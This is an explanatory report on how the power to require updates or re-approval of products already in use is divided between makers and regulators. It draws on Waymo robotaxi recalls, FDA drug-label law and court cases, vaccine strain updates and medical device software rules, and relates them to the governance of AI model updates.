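# Who decides when a deployed AI system must be updated or re-approved: developers or regulators

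## Who decides that a product in use must change

Products that can injure people often change after they are sold. A drug company adds a warning to a label, a carmaker sends new software to cars already on the road, or an AI developer retrains a chatbot that people are using. An update here means any change to a product in use. Makers usually prefer to decide on updates themselves, but public authorities want a say in some of them. That can include requiring re-approval, a regulator's new decision that a changed product may be sold or used. How makers and authorities divide these decisions varies a great deal by industry, and it is still unsettled for AI systems.

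In 2026, both Alphabet's robotaxi company, Waymo, and a state regulator made decisions about a single fault: Waymo's driverless cars were driving into closed freeway construction zones. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* reports at least 13 cases, six in Phoenix and seven in San Francisco. Waymo took its cars off freeways in May. In June, while still developing a fix, it filed a recall of 3,871 vehicles with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety. The cars were back on freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. On 5 November, three of them drove into another construction zone, and the next day one tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic in San Francisco. On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo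 from the state's freeways. The DMV said the ban would stay until Waymo demonstrated that it had taken "effective corrective actions", according to Kelety (2026), *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*.

### Four powers

In the Waymo case, control over updates consisted of four separate powers, and no single party held all of them.

One of these powers is to judge that a product must change. Waymo exercised it in May, and the DMV did so in November, when the agency called the company's freeway driving an imminent hazard. Someone can think a product must change without having this power. In late 2025, after Waymo's robotaxis had repeatedly passed stopped school buses, the school district in Austin, Texas, asked the company to stop operating around pick-up and drop-off times. Waymo declined. The district's police chief said the company "did not agree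 with our risk assessment" (WSMV, *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say*, 2025).

Someone must also judge whether a change is material, meaning large enough that the rules require a new assessment, report or approval. Each law has its own test and name for this. A maker that classifies its own changes also decides which of them the regulator hears about. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that AI governance frameworks rely on vague phrases such as "material change" and rarely attach a measurable threshold. The paper proposes three triggers instead. A marked shift in what a model can do, or in what it refuses to do, would require a full re-evaluation. A smaller drift in its behaviour on a fixed set of prompts would require new documentation, and a change to a component such as a safety filter would require a logged disclosure. The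 paper's thresholds are only examples, so the hard work of setting actual ones remains.

In California, the DMV now has the power to approve, meaning the power to let a particular change go ahead. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the department will review evidence that Waymo's cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, then decide whether freeway service resumes.

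The last power is to stop use and set the terms of return. Waymo says it voluntarily restricted its freeway driving in May and sent the cars back two months later. In November it had to satisfy the DMV, which pointed out that the new incidents came after the corrective actions that followed the May incidents. This power usually passes from the maker to the regulator in this way, when the maker declares a fault fixed and the fault recurs.

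### Approval, notification and recall

Where a product needs approval before sale, nobody may sell it, or a changed version of it, until an authority has agreed. A refusal need not be final. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for governing the most capable AI models, would let regulators respond to unconvincing safety tests by requiring more tests, stronger safeguards or further training.

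Under notification after the fact, the maker changes the product and then tells the authority. Waymo did this when it updated its software on 17 November 2025 to fix a school-bus fault. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses. The company's formal filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), is dated 10 December, 23 days after the update, by which time every affected car had the new software. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, is examining further school-bus incidents in Austin from January 2026. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* adds that NHTSA began an inquiry on 6 November 2026 into whether the fix had worked, and that most of the reported incidents came after the update. These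 later incidents suggest that the update left part of the fault in place, but they do not prove that it achieved nothing, because they span nearly a year of driving.

A recall is the legal process for correcting or withdrawing a defective product, and the product often stays where it is. US rules for food, medicines and medical devices, published in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), define a recall as a firm's "removal or correction" of a product that violates the law seriously enough for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to take legal action. A correction can be a repair, a modification or a new label. If the violation is minor, or there is none, the same repair is instead called a "market withdrawal". Manufacturers usually start device recalls themselves, and the FDA rarely orders one, according to the hospital supply association AHRMM (2021). The FDA's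 rules, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, allow a firm to begin the correction while officials are still reviewing the recall.

A regulator can also approve an update and class the same update as a recall. In 2017 the FDA announced a recall of 465,000 Abbott pacemakers because hackers could have reprogrammed them. Fortune (2017) reported that the remedy was a software upgrade that took about three minutes and required no surgery. According to the FDA's notice, reprinted in iData Research's *Firmware Update to Address Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities*, the agency had approved the upgrade and also classed it as a recall.

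### What a delay costs

Prior review takes time, and during that time the unrepaired product stays in use. Suppose that a regulator wants T days to examine a repair before anyone installs it. Let h be the harm that the unrepaired product does each day, p the chance that the update is itself faulty, D the harm that a faulty update would do, and c the chance that review catches the fault. Waiting costs h × T. Review prevents p × c × D on average. It therefore pays when

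p × c × D > h × T

In this hypothetical example, the unrepaired product injures two people a day, review takes 30 days, 5% of updates are faulty (p = 0.05), and review catches 60% of the faults (c = 0.6).

| Injuries from a faulty update (D) | Injuries that review prevents, on average | Injuries during the 30-day wait | Break-even length of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 | 60 | 15 days |
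| 2,000 | 60 | 60 | 30 days |
| 4,000 | 120 | 60 | 60 days |

The regulator should allow the repair immediately or finish reviewing it in under 15 days if D = 1,000, but a month's wait is justified if D = 4,000.

Real values of p are hard to find. For the pacemakers, BioSpace reports that in the manufacturer's earlier upgrades, 0.161 percent of devices reverted to the old software and 0.003 percent stopped working altogether. At the second rate, about 14 of the 465,000 pacemakers would stop working. The FDA and Abbott advised doctors to discuss the upgrade at the patient's next regular visit, which implies that they thought the daily risk from hackers was low.

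Ordinary software has done much worse. In *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002) followed 112 security patches and found that vendors later revised or withdrew 20 of them, about 18 percent. For those 20, the median time until someone announced the problem was 17.5 days. The patches date from around 1999 to 2001, so the rate may no longer hold, but the reasoning about when to install them does. Beattie and colleagues advised administrators to wait 10 or 30 days, because other people would install the patch in the meantime and discover its faults. They conceded in a note that the advice would work much less well if everybody followed it. The same problem arises when a regulator holds an update back from everyone, because there are no early users and c depends entirely on what testing can find.

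The inequality also assumes a single decision-maker with a single set of numbers, but two honest parties could dispute every term. In practice the maker knows far more about the product. Waymo has its own driving records, while the Austin school district had footage from cameras on its buses, and the two reached opposite conclusions about the same cars. The parties involved also have different things to lose. A delay costs the company revenue, whereas a bad update may injure passengers and bystanders. An official who approves a faulty update can expect public blame, but is seldom blamed for injuries that occur while a good update awaits approval.

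Restricting the product in the meantime can often make waiting less harmful. After a Waymo car drove into a flooded road in April 2026, the company tightened its weather limits and changed its maps the same day. The final remedy was still in development, according to a letter from NHTSA. Such restrictions lower h, though riders lose some service.

The calculation changes more fundamentally when an update loosens a safeguard. Many AI systems include a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it judges dangerous. It also blocks some harmless requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the company accepted more of these errors when it strengthened the classifier on its model Claude Fable 5. Relaxing a classifier does not fix a dangerous fault, so the harm from waiting is mainly lost benefit, equal to b × T, where b is the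 benefit lost each day. If, again for illustration, the stricter classifier wrongly blocks 10,000 requests a day, it blocks 300,000 harmless requests during a 30-day review. At D = 4,000, the review prevents 120 injuries, or one for every 2,500 requests blocked. No formula can show whether that is a good exchange. Some of the blocked requests may also come from people defending computer systems, in which case part of the lost benefit is safety.

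### What can change in an AI system

A developer can change an AI system's behaviour without changing the model. The model consists of weights, which are numbers set during training that determine how it responds. The provider surrounds the model with a system prompt (standing instructions sent with each user's request), safety classifiers, tools such as web search, and routing rules that choose which model answers. Access rules determine who may use the system and for what. Abraham and Bucknall observe that current obligations apply mainly to the weights, although many changes happen in the layers around them.

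The parts differ in how easily a developer can undo a change. A provider can restore an old system prompt in moments. Changes throughout the weights are harder to reverse piece by piece, and *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) notes that some partial changes also require the developer to restore a saved copy of the full model. Retraining can also have effects far from its target. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) gives the example of a medical update that changes a tenth of a model's legal answers. If the new answers are right as often as the old ones, an accuracy test will not reveal the change. In the calculation, c may be lower for AI updates than a reviewer supposes.

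Hosted AI models are also unusual in how quickly they can be changed. The pacemaker upgrade required each patient to see a doctor. Waymo could alter its whole fleet at once because it owned every car, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*. A hosted AI model runs on the provider's computers, and users only send it requests, so the provider can replace it for all of them between one request and the next. The model's name may stay the same when this happens. Abraham and Bucknall traced one identifier, "deepseek-chat", through ten documented releases of the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models over nineteen months. Some providers let customers choose a fixed, dated version, but the filters around it can still change. None of the nine providers in the study, which relied on public documents and ordinary access, gave outsiders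 a way to confirm that the model in service was the one in the published safety tests.

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so the developer can publish a corrected version but cannot change or withdraw the copies that other people already run. A faulty update to a hosted model reaches every user at once, but the provider can reverse it just as quickly if someone notices the fault.

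## Medicines: warning labels and vaccine strains

A medicine's label keeps changing even though its ingredients usually stay the same for decades. Doctors use the label to learn what the drug treats, how to give it and what harm it can do. Trials before approval seldom include more than a few thousand patients, so rare injuries may appear only after the drug goes on sale. In the United States, the manufacturer writes the label and the FDA approves its exact text. When a warning comes too late, each can argue that the other should have acted, and much of the law on this comes from patients' lawsuits. For influenza vaccines, public bodies instead choose the update and set its date.

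### Two routes to a new label

A manufacturer normally needs the FDA's approval before it changes a drug's label. It requests this by filing a supplement to the application on which the FDA first approved the drug. The current rule, *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA* in the eCFR, allows a manufacturer to ask for a faster review for public health reasons or if delay would cause it extraordinary hardship.

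The same rule contains a quicker route called "changes being effected". The manufacturer may use the new label as soon as the FDA receives the supplement. The agency reviews the change afterwards and can still reject it.

| Change to the label | When the manufacturer may use it |
|---|---|
| Adding or strengthening a warning, or a dosing instruction that makes the drug safer to use | When the FDA has received the supplement |
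| Deleting a false or unsupported claim that the drug works | When the FDA has received the supplement |
| Weakening a warning, or adding a new use for the drug | After the FDA approves |
| Changing the summary at the top of the label, apart from minor edits | After the FDA approves |
| Editorial corrections | At once, with a note in the next annual report |

A manufacturer can therefore add or strengthen warnings without the FDA's prior approval, but needs that approval to weaken or remove them or to make stronger claims for the drug. In the inequality p × c × D > h × T, D is small because an unnecessary warning usually does little damage, whereas each day without a necessary one may injure somebody. Unnecessary warnings can still lead patients to refuse a drug that would have helped them, or doctors to miss a serious warning in a long list. The summary is the most visible place for a warning,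 but a manufacturer has to wait for the FDA's approval to put one there. The reason for this exception is harder to see.

Changes to how a drug is made fall into similar classes, from those that need prior approval to those the manufacturer only has to report in its annual report. A manufacturer can also ask the FDA to approve a set of tests and passing criteria in advance, which may reduce the review needed for later manufacturing changes of the same type. The FDA's rules for device software use a related idea.

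Drug manufacturers must warn of hazards well before causation is proven. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2017), they must revise the label once there is "reasonable evidence of a causal association" between the drug and a clinically significant hazard. The quicker route uses the same standard, so a company with enough evidence to change a label on its own is generally also required to do so. Public Citizen, a consumer group, opposed the causal standard in its *Letter on the Ability of Drug Companies to Add Safety Warnings* when the FDA proposed adding it to the rule for the quicker route. The FDA's final rule (2008) kept the standard and also required the information to be newly acquired. A new analysis of old reports counts as newly acquired, which matters because a pattern may emerge only when someone adds up injuries that were reported one at a time.

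### Wyeth v. Levine

In April 2000 Diana Levine, a professional musician, went to a Vermont clinic with a migraine. A physician assistant injected Phenergan, an anti-nausea drug made by Wyeth, directly into a vein ("IV push"). The drug reached an artery, where it causes gangrene, and doctors amputated first her hand and then her forearm. The Supreme Court's *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) explains that a saline drip would have removed almost all of this danger, because the saline does not flow properly when the needle is outside the vein. Phenergan's label warned that injection into an artery could lead to amputation, but did not specifically warn about IV push. A Vermont jury found the label inadequate and awarded Levine $7.4 million.

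Wyeth replied that the FDA had settled the matter by approving the label in 1955 and later approving changes to it. If Vermont law now required a different label, Wyeth argued, the company could not obey both the state and the FDA, and in such a conflict federal law overrides state law (pre-emption). It also objected that lay jurors were replacing the judgment of an expert agency that had weighed the drug's risks against its benefits. By then the FDA took the same view, having declared in 2006 that an approved label was both a "floor" and a "ceiling", so states could not demand more.

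The Court ruled for Levine by six votes to three. Wyeth could have used the quicker route to add a stronger warning and had good reason to do so, since there had been at least 20 similar amputations before Levine's and the company had known of the first since 1967. The majority held that under federal law "the manufacturer bears responsibility for the content of its label at all times". The Court allowed one exception, for manufacturers with "clear evidence" that the FDA would have rejected the stronger warning, but Wyeth had none. Neither the company nor the government could name a case in which the FDA had punished a manufacturer for strengthening a warning this way.

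The correspondence between Wyeth and the FDA makes it hard to believe the agency had weighed the question. In 1987 the FDA suggested new wording on arterial injection, and Wyeth submitted it the next year. The agency did not respond until 1996, when it told Wyeth to keep the old text. It also took 17 years to approve an application Wyeth had filed in 1981. The trial judge found that neither side had given more than passing attention to the choice between push and drip. Wyeth's point about lay jurors would be stronger where an agency had studied the risk, because a jury sees one injured patient and none of the people the drug helped.

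*Merck v. Albrecht* (2019) came closer to that situation. Merck had told the FDA about thigh fractures in patients taking Fosamax, its osteoporosis drug, and in 2008 proposed a warning that called them "stress fractures". The FDA let Merck list fractures among the drug's side effects but rejected the proposed warning. It later required a warning about unusual thigh fractures, and patients injured in the meantime sued. The Supreme Court held that "clear evidence" requires a manufacturer to show that it fully informed the FDA of the reasons for the warning, and that the FDA then told it that it would not approve such a warning. A judge, not a jury, decides whether the manufacturer has shown this. The Court left lower courts to apply the test, and in 2024 a federal appeals court ruled against Merck because the FDA's letter rejecting the warning could be read as an objection to the term "stress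 fractures" rather than to any warning at all.

The test gives companies a reason to send the FDA their evidence early and in full, since a company that withholds evidence loses the defence. It also makes the wording of a refusal very important, because an official who rejects a badly worded draft without explaining why may leave patients unwarned and the company liable.

### Generic drugs

Most of this reasoning fails for generic drugs, the cheaper copies that other companies sell once a brand-name drug loses its patent protection. Since 1984, a generic manufacturer has been able to win approval without repeating the original trials by showing that its product is equivalent to the brand-name drug and carries the same label. The FDA reads the same-label requirement as a continuing duty, so a generic manufacturer may use the quicker route to copy a change to the brand-name label or to follow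 the FDA's instructions, but not to add a warning of its own.

Doctors prescribed Reglan, a digestive drug, to Gladys Mensing and Julie Demahy, and their pharmacists supplied generic versions. After several years, both women had tardive dyskinesia, a severe movement disorder. Studies cited in the Supreme Court's *PLIVA, Inc. v. Mensing* (2011) found the disorder in up to 29 percent of patients who took the drug for several years. The women sued the generic manufacturers for failing to warn them adequately and lost by five votes to four.

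The majority asked what each company could do independently. Wyeth could have changed its label by itself, whereas a generic manufacturer could only ask the FDA for help and hope the agency would persuade the brand-name company to change its label. Because the generic manufacturers could not lawfully do what state law demanded on their own, the majority held that federal law blocked the claims. Justice Sotomayor objected in dissent that the manufacturers could have proposed a stronger label to the FDA but had not tried, and that nobody knew whether the agency would have refused. The majority called this a fair argument but thought that accepting it would make pre-emption meaningless, because one can almost always imagine the government giving permission.

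The majority also conceded that, from the patients' perspective, the distinction from Levine's case "makes little sense". Had Mensing and Demahy taken the brand-name pills, they could have sued. The FDA offered some reassurance that genuinely new information about drugs old enough to have generic copies is rare. Reglan fits that argument poorly, because it had been on sale since 1980 when its label gained an instruction in 2004 not to exceed 12 weeks of treatment, and in 2009 the FDA ordered its strongest form of warning.

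*Mutual Pharmaceutical v. Bartlett* (2013) ruled out another ground for suing. Karen Bartlett took a generic version of the painkiller sulindac and developed toxic epidermal necrolysis, a severe skin reaction that left her disfigured and nearly blind. The label listed the condition as a possible reaction, but its warnings mentioned severe skin reactions and deaths only in general terms (Faegre Drinker, 2013). Bartlett argued that the drug itself was defective. The Center for Progressive Reform explains that the manufacturer could not change the drug's composition either, because federal law required the same active ingredient as in the brand-name drug.

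The lower court had said the company could have stopped selling sulindac. The Supreme Court rejected this argument by five votes to four and, according to Ballard Spahr's *Supreme Court Rejects ‘Stop-Selling’ Argument in Conflict Preemption Cases*, overturned an award of $21 million. If being able to leave the market removed every conflict, *Mensing* would have been decided the other way. The dissenters thought leaving the market was a real option. According to Singh (2013) in *Details*, Justice Sotomayor wrote that the decision left a seriously injured customer with no remedy.

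The FDA (2013) proposed to end the difference that November. The rule would have let generic manufacturers strengthen a warning through the quicker route, and their labels could have differed from the brand-name label while the agency reviewed the change. It would also have exposed them to liability, since the reasoning in *Mensing* depended on their being unable to change their labels on their own. Generic manufacturers objected that the rule would raise their costs and that different warnings on equivalent drugs would confuse doctors. The FDA withdrew the proposal in December 2018.

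### Orders from the FDA

Until 2007 the FDA could not order a company to change the label of an approved drug. It could ask, negotiate, or threaten to act against the product. Congress then gave it the power, under section 505(o)(4) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, to require a change based on new safety information.

Without an extension or an appeal, the procedure takes at most 90 days from when the FDA notifies the manufacturer, not counting the time the agency spends deciding whether to begin. The company first has 30 days to propose new wording or explain why it thinks no change is due. If the FDA disagrees, the two sides have up to 30 days to discuss it, unless the agency extends the talks. The FDA then has 15 days to issue an order, after which the company has 15 days to submit the required label or five days to appeal. The agency can shorten these periods to protect public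 health. If the brand-name version is no longer on sale, the FDA can direct the order to the makers of generic copies.

The 90-day timetable is quick compared with the history of Phenergan's label, but it applies only after the FDA has noticed a danger, and the manufacturer often receives injury reports first. Congress seems to have had this in mind. The Supreme Court noted in Levine's case that Congress left out a Senate provision requiring the FDA to approve all label changes in advance, and that it stated that manufacturers remain responsible for updating their labels. The FDA's attention matters much more for generic drugs, because their makers cannot change the labels on their own.

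The FDA can also withdraw a drug's approval after offering its manufacturer a hearing. Companies often take a dangerous drug off the market themselves, but they need the agency's agreement to bring it back on new terms. In November 2000 the manufacturer of Lotronex, a treatment for irritable bowel syndrome, withdrew it less than a year after approval because some patients had suffered serious bowel damage and a few had died. Other patients campaigned for its return. In June 2002 the FDA approved a supplement that allowed sales to resume with stronger warnings, for women with severe symptoms whose doctors had enrolled in a prescribing programme.

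### Pesticide labels

For pesticides, an agency's decision about a label can block state lawsuits entirely. John Durnell of St. Louis said long use of the weedkiller Roundup had given him non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a blood cancer. A Missouri court awarded him $1.25 million because the label carried no cancer warning, as News From The States reports. Monsanto, which makes Roundup, and its parent company, Bayer, deny any link. On 25 June 2026 the Supreme Court threw out the verdict, seven to two.

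The federal pesticide law forbids states to impose labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. According to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Monsanto v. Durnell*, the Court's main step was to treat the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) decision, when it registered Roundup, that the label needed no cancer warning as a federal requirement, which a state jury could not alter. The Missouri appeals court had reasoned that Monsanto was not powerless, because it could have asked the EPA for a different label, according to FindLaw. The generic drug companies had faced much the same argument in *Mensing*.

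Justice Sotomayor, who wrote the dissent in *Mensing*, joined the majority in *Durnell* (Hjelmaas, *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*). Congress wrote an explicit pre-emption clause for pesticides but, as the Court had stressed in Levine's case, none for prescription drugs, so *Durnell* gives prescription drug companies little new help. The law firm Dechert expects the reasoning to reach other products with similar clauses, including over-the-counter medicines. Extending it to those medicines may be harder than it sounds, because Congress expressly preserved product liability suits for them.

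### Influenza strains

Influenza viruses mutate continually, so a vaccine that matched last winter's viruses may protect poorly against next winter's. Manufacturers do not have to detect this themselves, because the World Health Organization (WHO) coordinates an annual update and national regulators decide whether to adopt its advice. The cycle for the northern hemisphere runs roughly as follows.

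| Time of year | Step |
|---|---|
| All year | National laboratories collect samples from patients and send a selection to WHO's collaborating centres |
| By February | The centres sequence the viruses and test whether antibodies raised against the current vaccine strains still recognise them |
| Late February | WHO recommends strains for the following winter |
| March | The FDA chooses the strains for US vaccines, usually after a public meeting of outside advisers |
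| Spring | Laboratories supply vaccine viruses that grow well in production, manufacturers make the vaccine, and regulators' laboratories prepare the reagents for measuring its strength |
| Early summer | Manufacturers file strain-change supplements, and the FDA approves them |
| Late summer and autumn | Manufacturers ship the batches that the FDA has released, and vaccination begins |

WHO also recommends flu vaccine strains each September for the southern hemisphere. In the United States, the FDA usually meets with its advisers before choosing strains, but it can choose them without a meeting. In 2025 it cancelled the March meeting and chose the strains after consulting other federal experts.

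The FDA can approve the new strain quickly in early summer because it does not ask for a new clinical trial. If the manufacturer uses the same process, the FDA treats the new strain as a change to a licensed vaccine. It checks the identity of the virus, the quality of production and the strength of the doses. European regulators required a small trial for each year's vaccine until the mid-2010s. A trial large enough to show whether the vaccine prevents illness would take a whole winter, and by then the strains might be out of date again.

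This shortcut assumes that a vaccine made by an established process will behave like earlier ones. That assumption failed in Australia in 2010, when young children who had received that year's vaccine from the manufacturer CSL had convulsions brought on by fever at a much higher rate than in earlier years. In April the authorities suspended influenza vaccination for healthy children under five. They allowed it again at the end of July, but only with other companies' vaccines. Later research traced the fevers to how CSL's process broke up the new strains. Such failures have been rare over decades of annual changes, so p is probably low, but the Australian case shows that a strain change can affect safety as well as effectiveness.

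A fixed calendar has a drawback, because the viruses can change in the six months or more between the choice of strains and the first injections. After WHO chose the strains for the winter of 2014–15, a different form of one virus, H3N2, spread widely. In the United States that season, the vaccine reduced the risk of influenza illness requiring medical care by only about 19 percent. In February 2019 WHO postponed its choice of the H3N2 strain by a month to gather more evidence, which shortened the time left for production.

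The public bodies can also remove a component. The B/Yamagata family of influenza viruses has not been confirmed in circulation since March 2020, and in 2023 WHO advised that vaccines no longer needed to include it. US manufacturers cut their vaccines from four strains to three for the 2024–25 season. A company acting alone might have hesitated to sell a vaccine with fewer strains than its competitors'.

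### COVID-19 strains

Regulators borrowed this system for COVID-19 vaccines, though the evidence was more disputed. In June 2022 the FDA's advisers voted 19 to 2 to add a component from the Omicron variant to booster doses. Manufacturers had tested boosters based on BA.1, an early form of Omicron, in people. The FDA instead asked for boosters based on the newer BA.4 and BA.5 forms, and authorised them at the end of August before their human trials had produced results. It relied on the human data for BA.1, tests in mice and experience with the original vaccine. Britain had approved a BA.1 booster two weeks earlier, so patients there received a vaccine that had been tested in people but targeted an older form of Omicron.

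Critics, including one of the two advisers who had voted no, doubted the new boosters would work better than the old ones. Small laboratory studies that autumn found little difference in the antibodies the two produced, while Moderna's own trial found a clear advantage for its new version. Antibody levels are an indirect measure of protection.

In 2023 the FDA moved towards updating COVID-19 vaccines annually, choosing a strain in June for vaccines released in September, but the dominant variant has changed between updates. The agency chose XBB.1.5 in June 2023, and by January 2024 JN.1 was dominant in the United States. In June 2024 the FDA first told manufacturers to use JN.1, then said within days that it preferred KP.2, a descendant of JN.1, where feasible. Pfizer and Moderna could switch because their mRNA vaccines are quick to redesign. Novavax stayed with JN.1 because it grows the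 viral protein in cells, which takes longer. The agency accepted both versions.

By 2025 the dispute was over whether changing a vaccine's strain made it a new product. The FDA missed its April target date for deciding on full approval of Novavax's COVID-19 vaccine. The agency's commissioner, Marty Makary, argued publicly that the version with an updated strain was a new product and needed new clinical studies. On that view, a strain change would be material for COVID-19 vaccines, even though the FDA routinely approves such changes for influenza vaccines every year. The FDA approved Novavax's vaccine in May, but only for people aged 65 and over and younger people at higher risk, and it asked for a further trial.

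The agency then extended this approach to the other manufacturers. It would continue to accept antibody data for older and high-risk people, but it wanted randomised, placebo-controlled trials for healthy younger people. The vaccines it approved in August 2025 for the 2025–26 season carried similar limits. Supporters pointed out that most healthy people already had some immunity and faced a low risk of severe illness, so the benefit of another dose was uncertain. Opponents answered that a trial of each new strain would finish after the strain had been replaced. A trial would be too slow to guide the choice of each year's strain, but it could still measure whether annual doses help healthy adults in general, and those results might remain useful for several updates.

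## Medical device software and change plans approved in advance

Medical device software can change in any week, whereas flu vaccines change once a year on a timetable that public bodies set. In the United States, the manufacturer first decides whether the FDA should review a software change. Most AI devices reach the market through a procedure called 510(k). To get FDA clearance this way, the manufacturer shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, usually without a clinical trial. The software company IntuitionLabs counted 1,614 entries on the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices on 5 September 2026, and 96.2 percent had come through 510(k). New types of device with low or moderate risk use a procedure called De Novo, and the riskiest devices, such as pacemakers, need premarket approval.

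The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, which software rarely does.

### When a change needs a new clearance

A manufacturer must file a new 510(k) before selling a device with a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" or a major change in its intended use (the medical purpose for which the company sells it). The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) sets out the questions a company should ask itself.

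| Question about the change | If the answer is yes |
|---|---|
| Does it only strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect on the device? | Probably no new 510(k) |
| Does it only return the device to the specification that the FDA last cleared? | Probably no new 510(k) |
| Does it create or alter a risk of serious harm that the cleared device does not already control, or does preventing such harm take a new or changed safety measure? | Probably a new 510(k) |
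| Could it significantly affect how well the device does its medical job? | Probably a new 510(k) |

Because of the word "could" in this standard, a company must file whenever its risk assessment finds that a change could have a significant effect, even if the new version then passes every test. If the company decides not to file, an unexpected test result reopens that decision. A company will probably also need a new clearance if it rewrites its software to make patients' results significantly better or to reduce a known danger.

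Drug companies, by contrast, may strengthen a warning before the FDA has reviewed the change. A new warning doesn't change the drug itself, but new code can break something in a device that used to work. The FDA's example is an operating system upgrade that disrupts other software in the device. Software faults also don't follow the usual statistics of wear and breakage, so companies often cannot estimate how likely a fault is to cause harm. In that case, the FDA tells them to judge the risk by its severity alone, which means ignoring p in the earlier calculation and considering only D.

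When a company decides that it need not file, it writes and keeps an internal memo explaining why, which manufacturers call a "letter to file". The FDA does not receive a copy, but the company must still test the change and show its records to any FDA investigator who asks. An investigator who reads the memo a year later may disagree with it, in which case the company has been illegally selling a device without the clearance it needed. The FDA can then send a warning letter, demand a submission or press for a recall. Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, compared recalls of AI devices with 43,100 recalls of other 510(k) devices. The recorded cause of 101 of those 43,100 recalls was "no marketing application", which may also cover products whose makers never applied at all.

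A company could also make a large change in small steps. Suppose the FDA clears software that finds 90 percent of tumours, and each of five updates loses one percentage point. No single update looks significant. The FDA therefore asks companies to compare each new version with the last version it cleared, so the fifth comparison is between 85 percent and 90. Once the total effect crosses the threshold, the company should file a new submission. That submission should also describe earlier changes the company made without filing, if they concern anything the original submission covered.

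### The dispute over the threshold

Congress brought medical devices under FDA review in 1976. According to the FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017), the agency has been trying almost since then to clarify which changes need a submission. In its January 1997 guidance, it conceded that manufacturers and its own staff sometimes interpreted "major" and "significant" differently.

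In 2011 the FDA published a draft to replace its 1997 guidance. Manufacturers expected the draft to make them file many more submissions for routine changes. According to the National Law Review, it caused such an uproar that Congress used the FDA Safety and Innovation Act of 2012 to order the agency to withdraw it and start again. The 1997 guidance stayed in force while the agency did so. The draft mattered even though FDA guidance isn't binding, because a company whose memo departs from the guidance has to defend that choice to an investigator, and most companies would rather file a submission.

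The FDA finished its replacement guidance in October 2017, with one document on device changes in general and another on software. The law firm Arnall Golden Gregory's *FDA Issues Guidance on Submitting 510(k)s for Changes to Existing Devices* lists the additions as specific examples, clearer terms, and advice on assessing risk and recording decisions. Scott Gottlieb, then the FDA's commissioner, said the new documents made the standard more predictable without changing it. A critic quoted by Healthcare Dive called any improvement marginal and wanted the FDA to assess software companies instead of reviewing each product. The FDA tried this with nine companies, including Apple and Fitbit, in a pilot that ended in 2022, and concluded it would need new powers from Congress to go further.

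### Patches, corrections and recall orders

Delaying a security patch is especially risky because attackers may exploit a weakness as soon as they learn of it. A patch that only fixes a security weakness usually needs no new 510(k), though the company must check for side effects and, if it finds any, work through the remaining questions. The 2017 guidance does not cover devices that need premarket approval, which helps explain why the FDA approved Abbott's pacemaker upgrade. Since 2023, the law has also required makers of new devices that can connect to the internet to patch ordinary weaknesses on a regular cycle and critical ones as soon as possible, so these companies can no longer choose to leave a serious weakness unpatched.

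A manufacturer that corrects devices already in use to reduce a risk to health must report the correction to the FDA within 10 working days of starting it. If the manufacturer judges that the correction does not address such a risk, it only has to keep a record. Under guidance from 2016, the FDA does not expect a report for a security fix if nobody has suffered serious harm and the company belongs to a group that shares information about security weaknesses, tells its customers about the problem within 30 days and fixes it within 60.

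A correction that returns a device to its cleared specification normally needs no new clearance, but one that alters the device may. If the cleared specification is itself at fault, the company cannot repair the device without altering it, so repairs to the most fundamental design errors are the most likely to wait for review.

Critics complain that manufacturers often start recalls late. Chen and colleagues cite Philips's sleep apnoea machines as an example. The FDA can order a recall if it finds a reasonable probability that a device will cause serious injury or death. It first orders the company to stop distributing the device and to tell users to stop using it. The FDA can require a recall only after the company has had a chance to ask for a hearing.

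### What a change plan contains

The ordinary test fits AI badly, because developers retrain a model to make it work better, and an update meant to improve results significantly needs a new clearance. In 2019 the FDA suggested reviewing future changes together with the device. It calls the document that describes them a predetermined change control plan. According to IntuitionLabs, Congress gave these plans a legal basis in 2022 through section 515C of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Once the FDA has authorised a plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without a new submission. The agency may set performance requirements for the changed device and require the manufacturer to notify it if the device does not work as intended.

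The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the current guidance for AI devices and replaces the December 2024 edition. A plan has three parts.

| Part | What the manufacturer writes |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each change it intends to make, and why |
| Modification protocol | How it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update, with pass marks set in advance |
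| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how it will reduce the risks |

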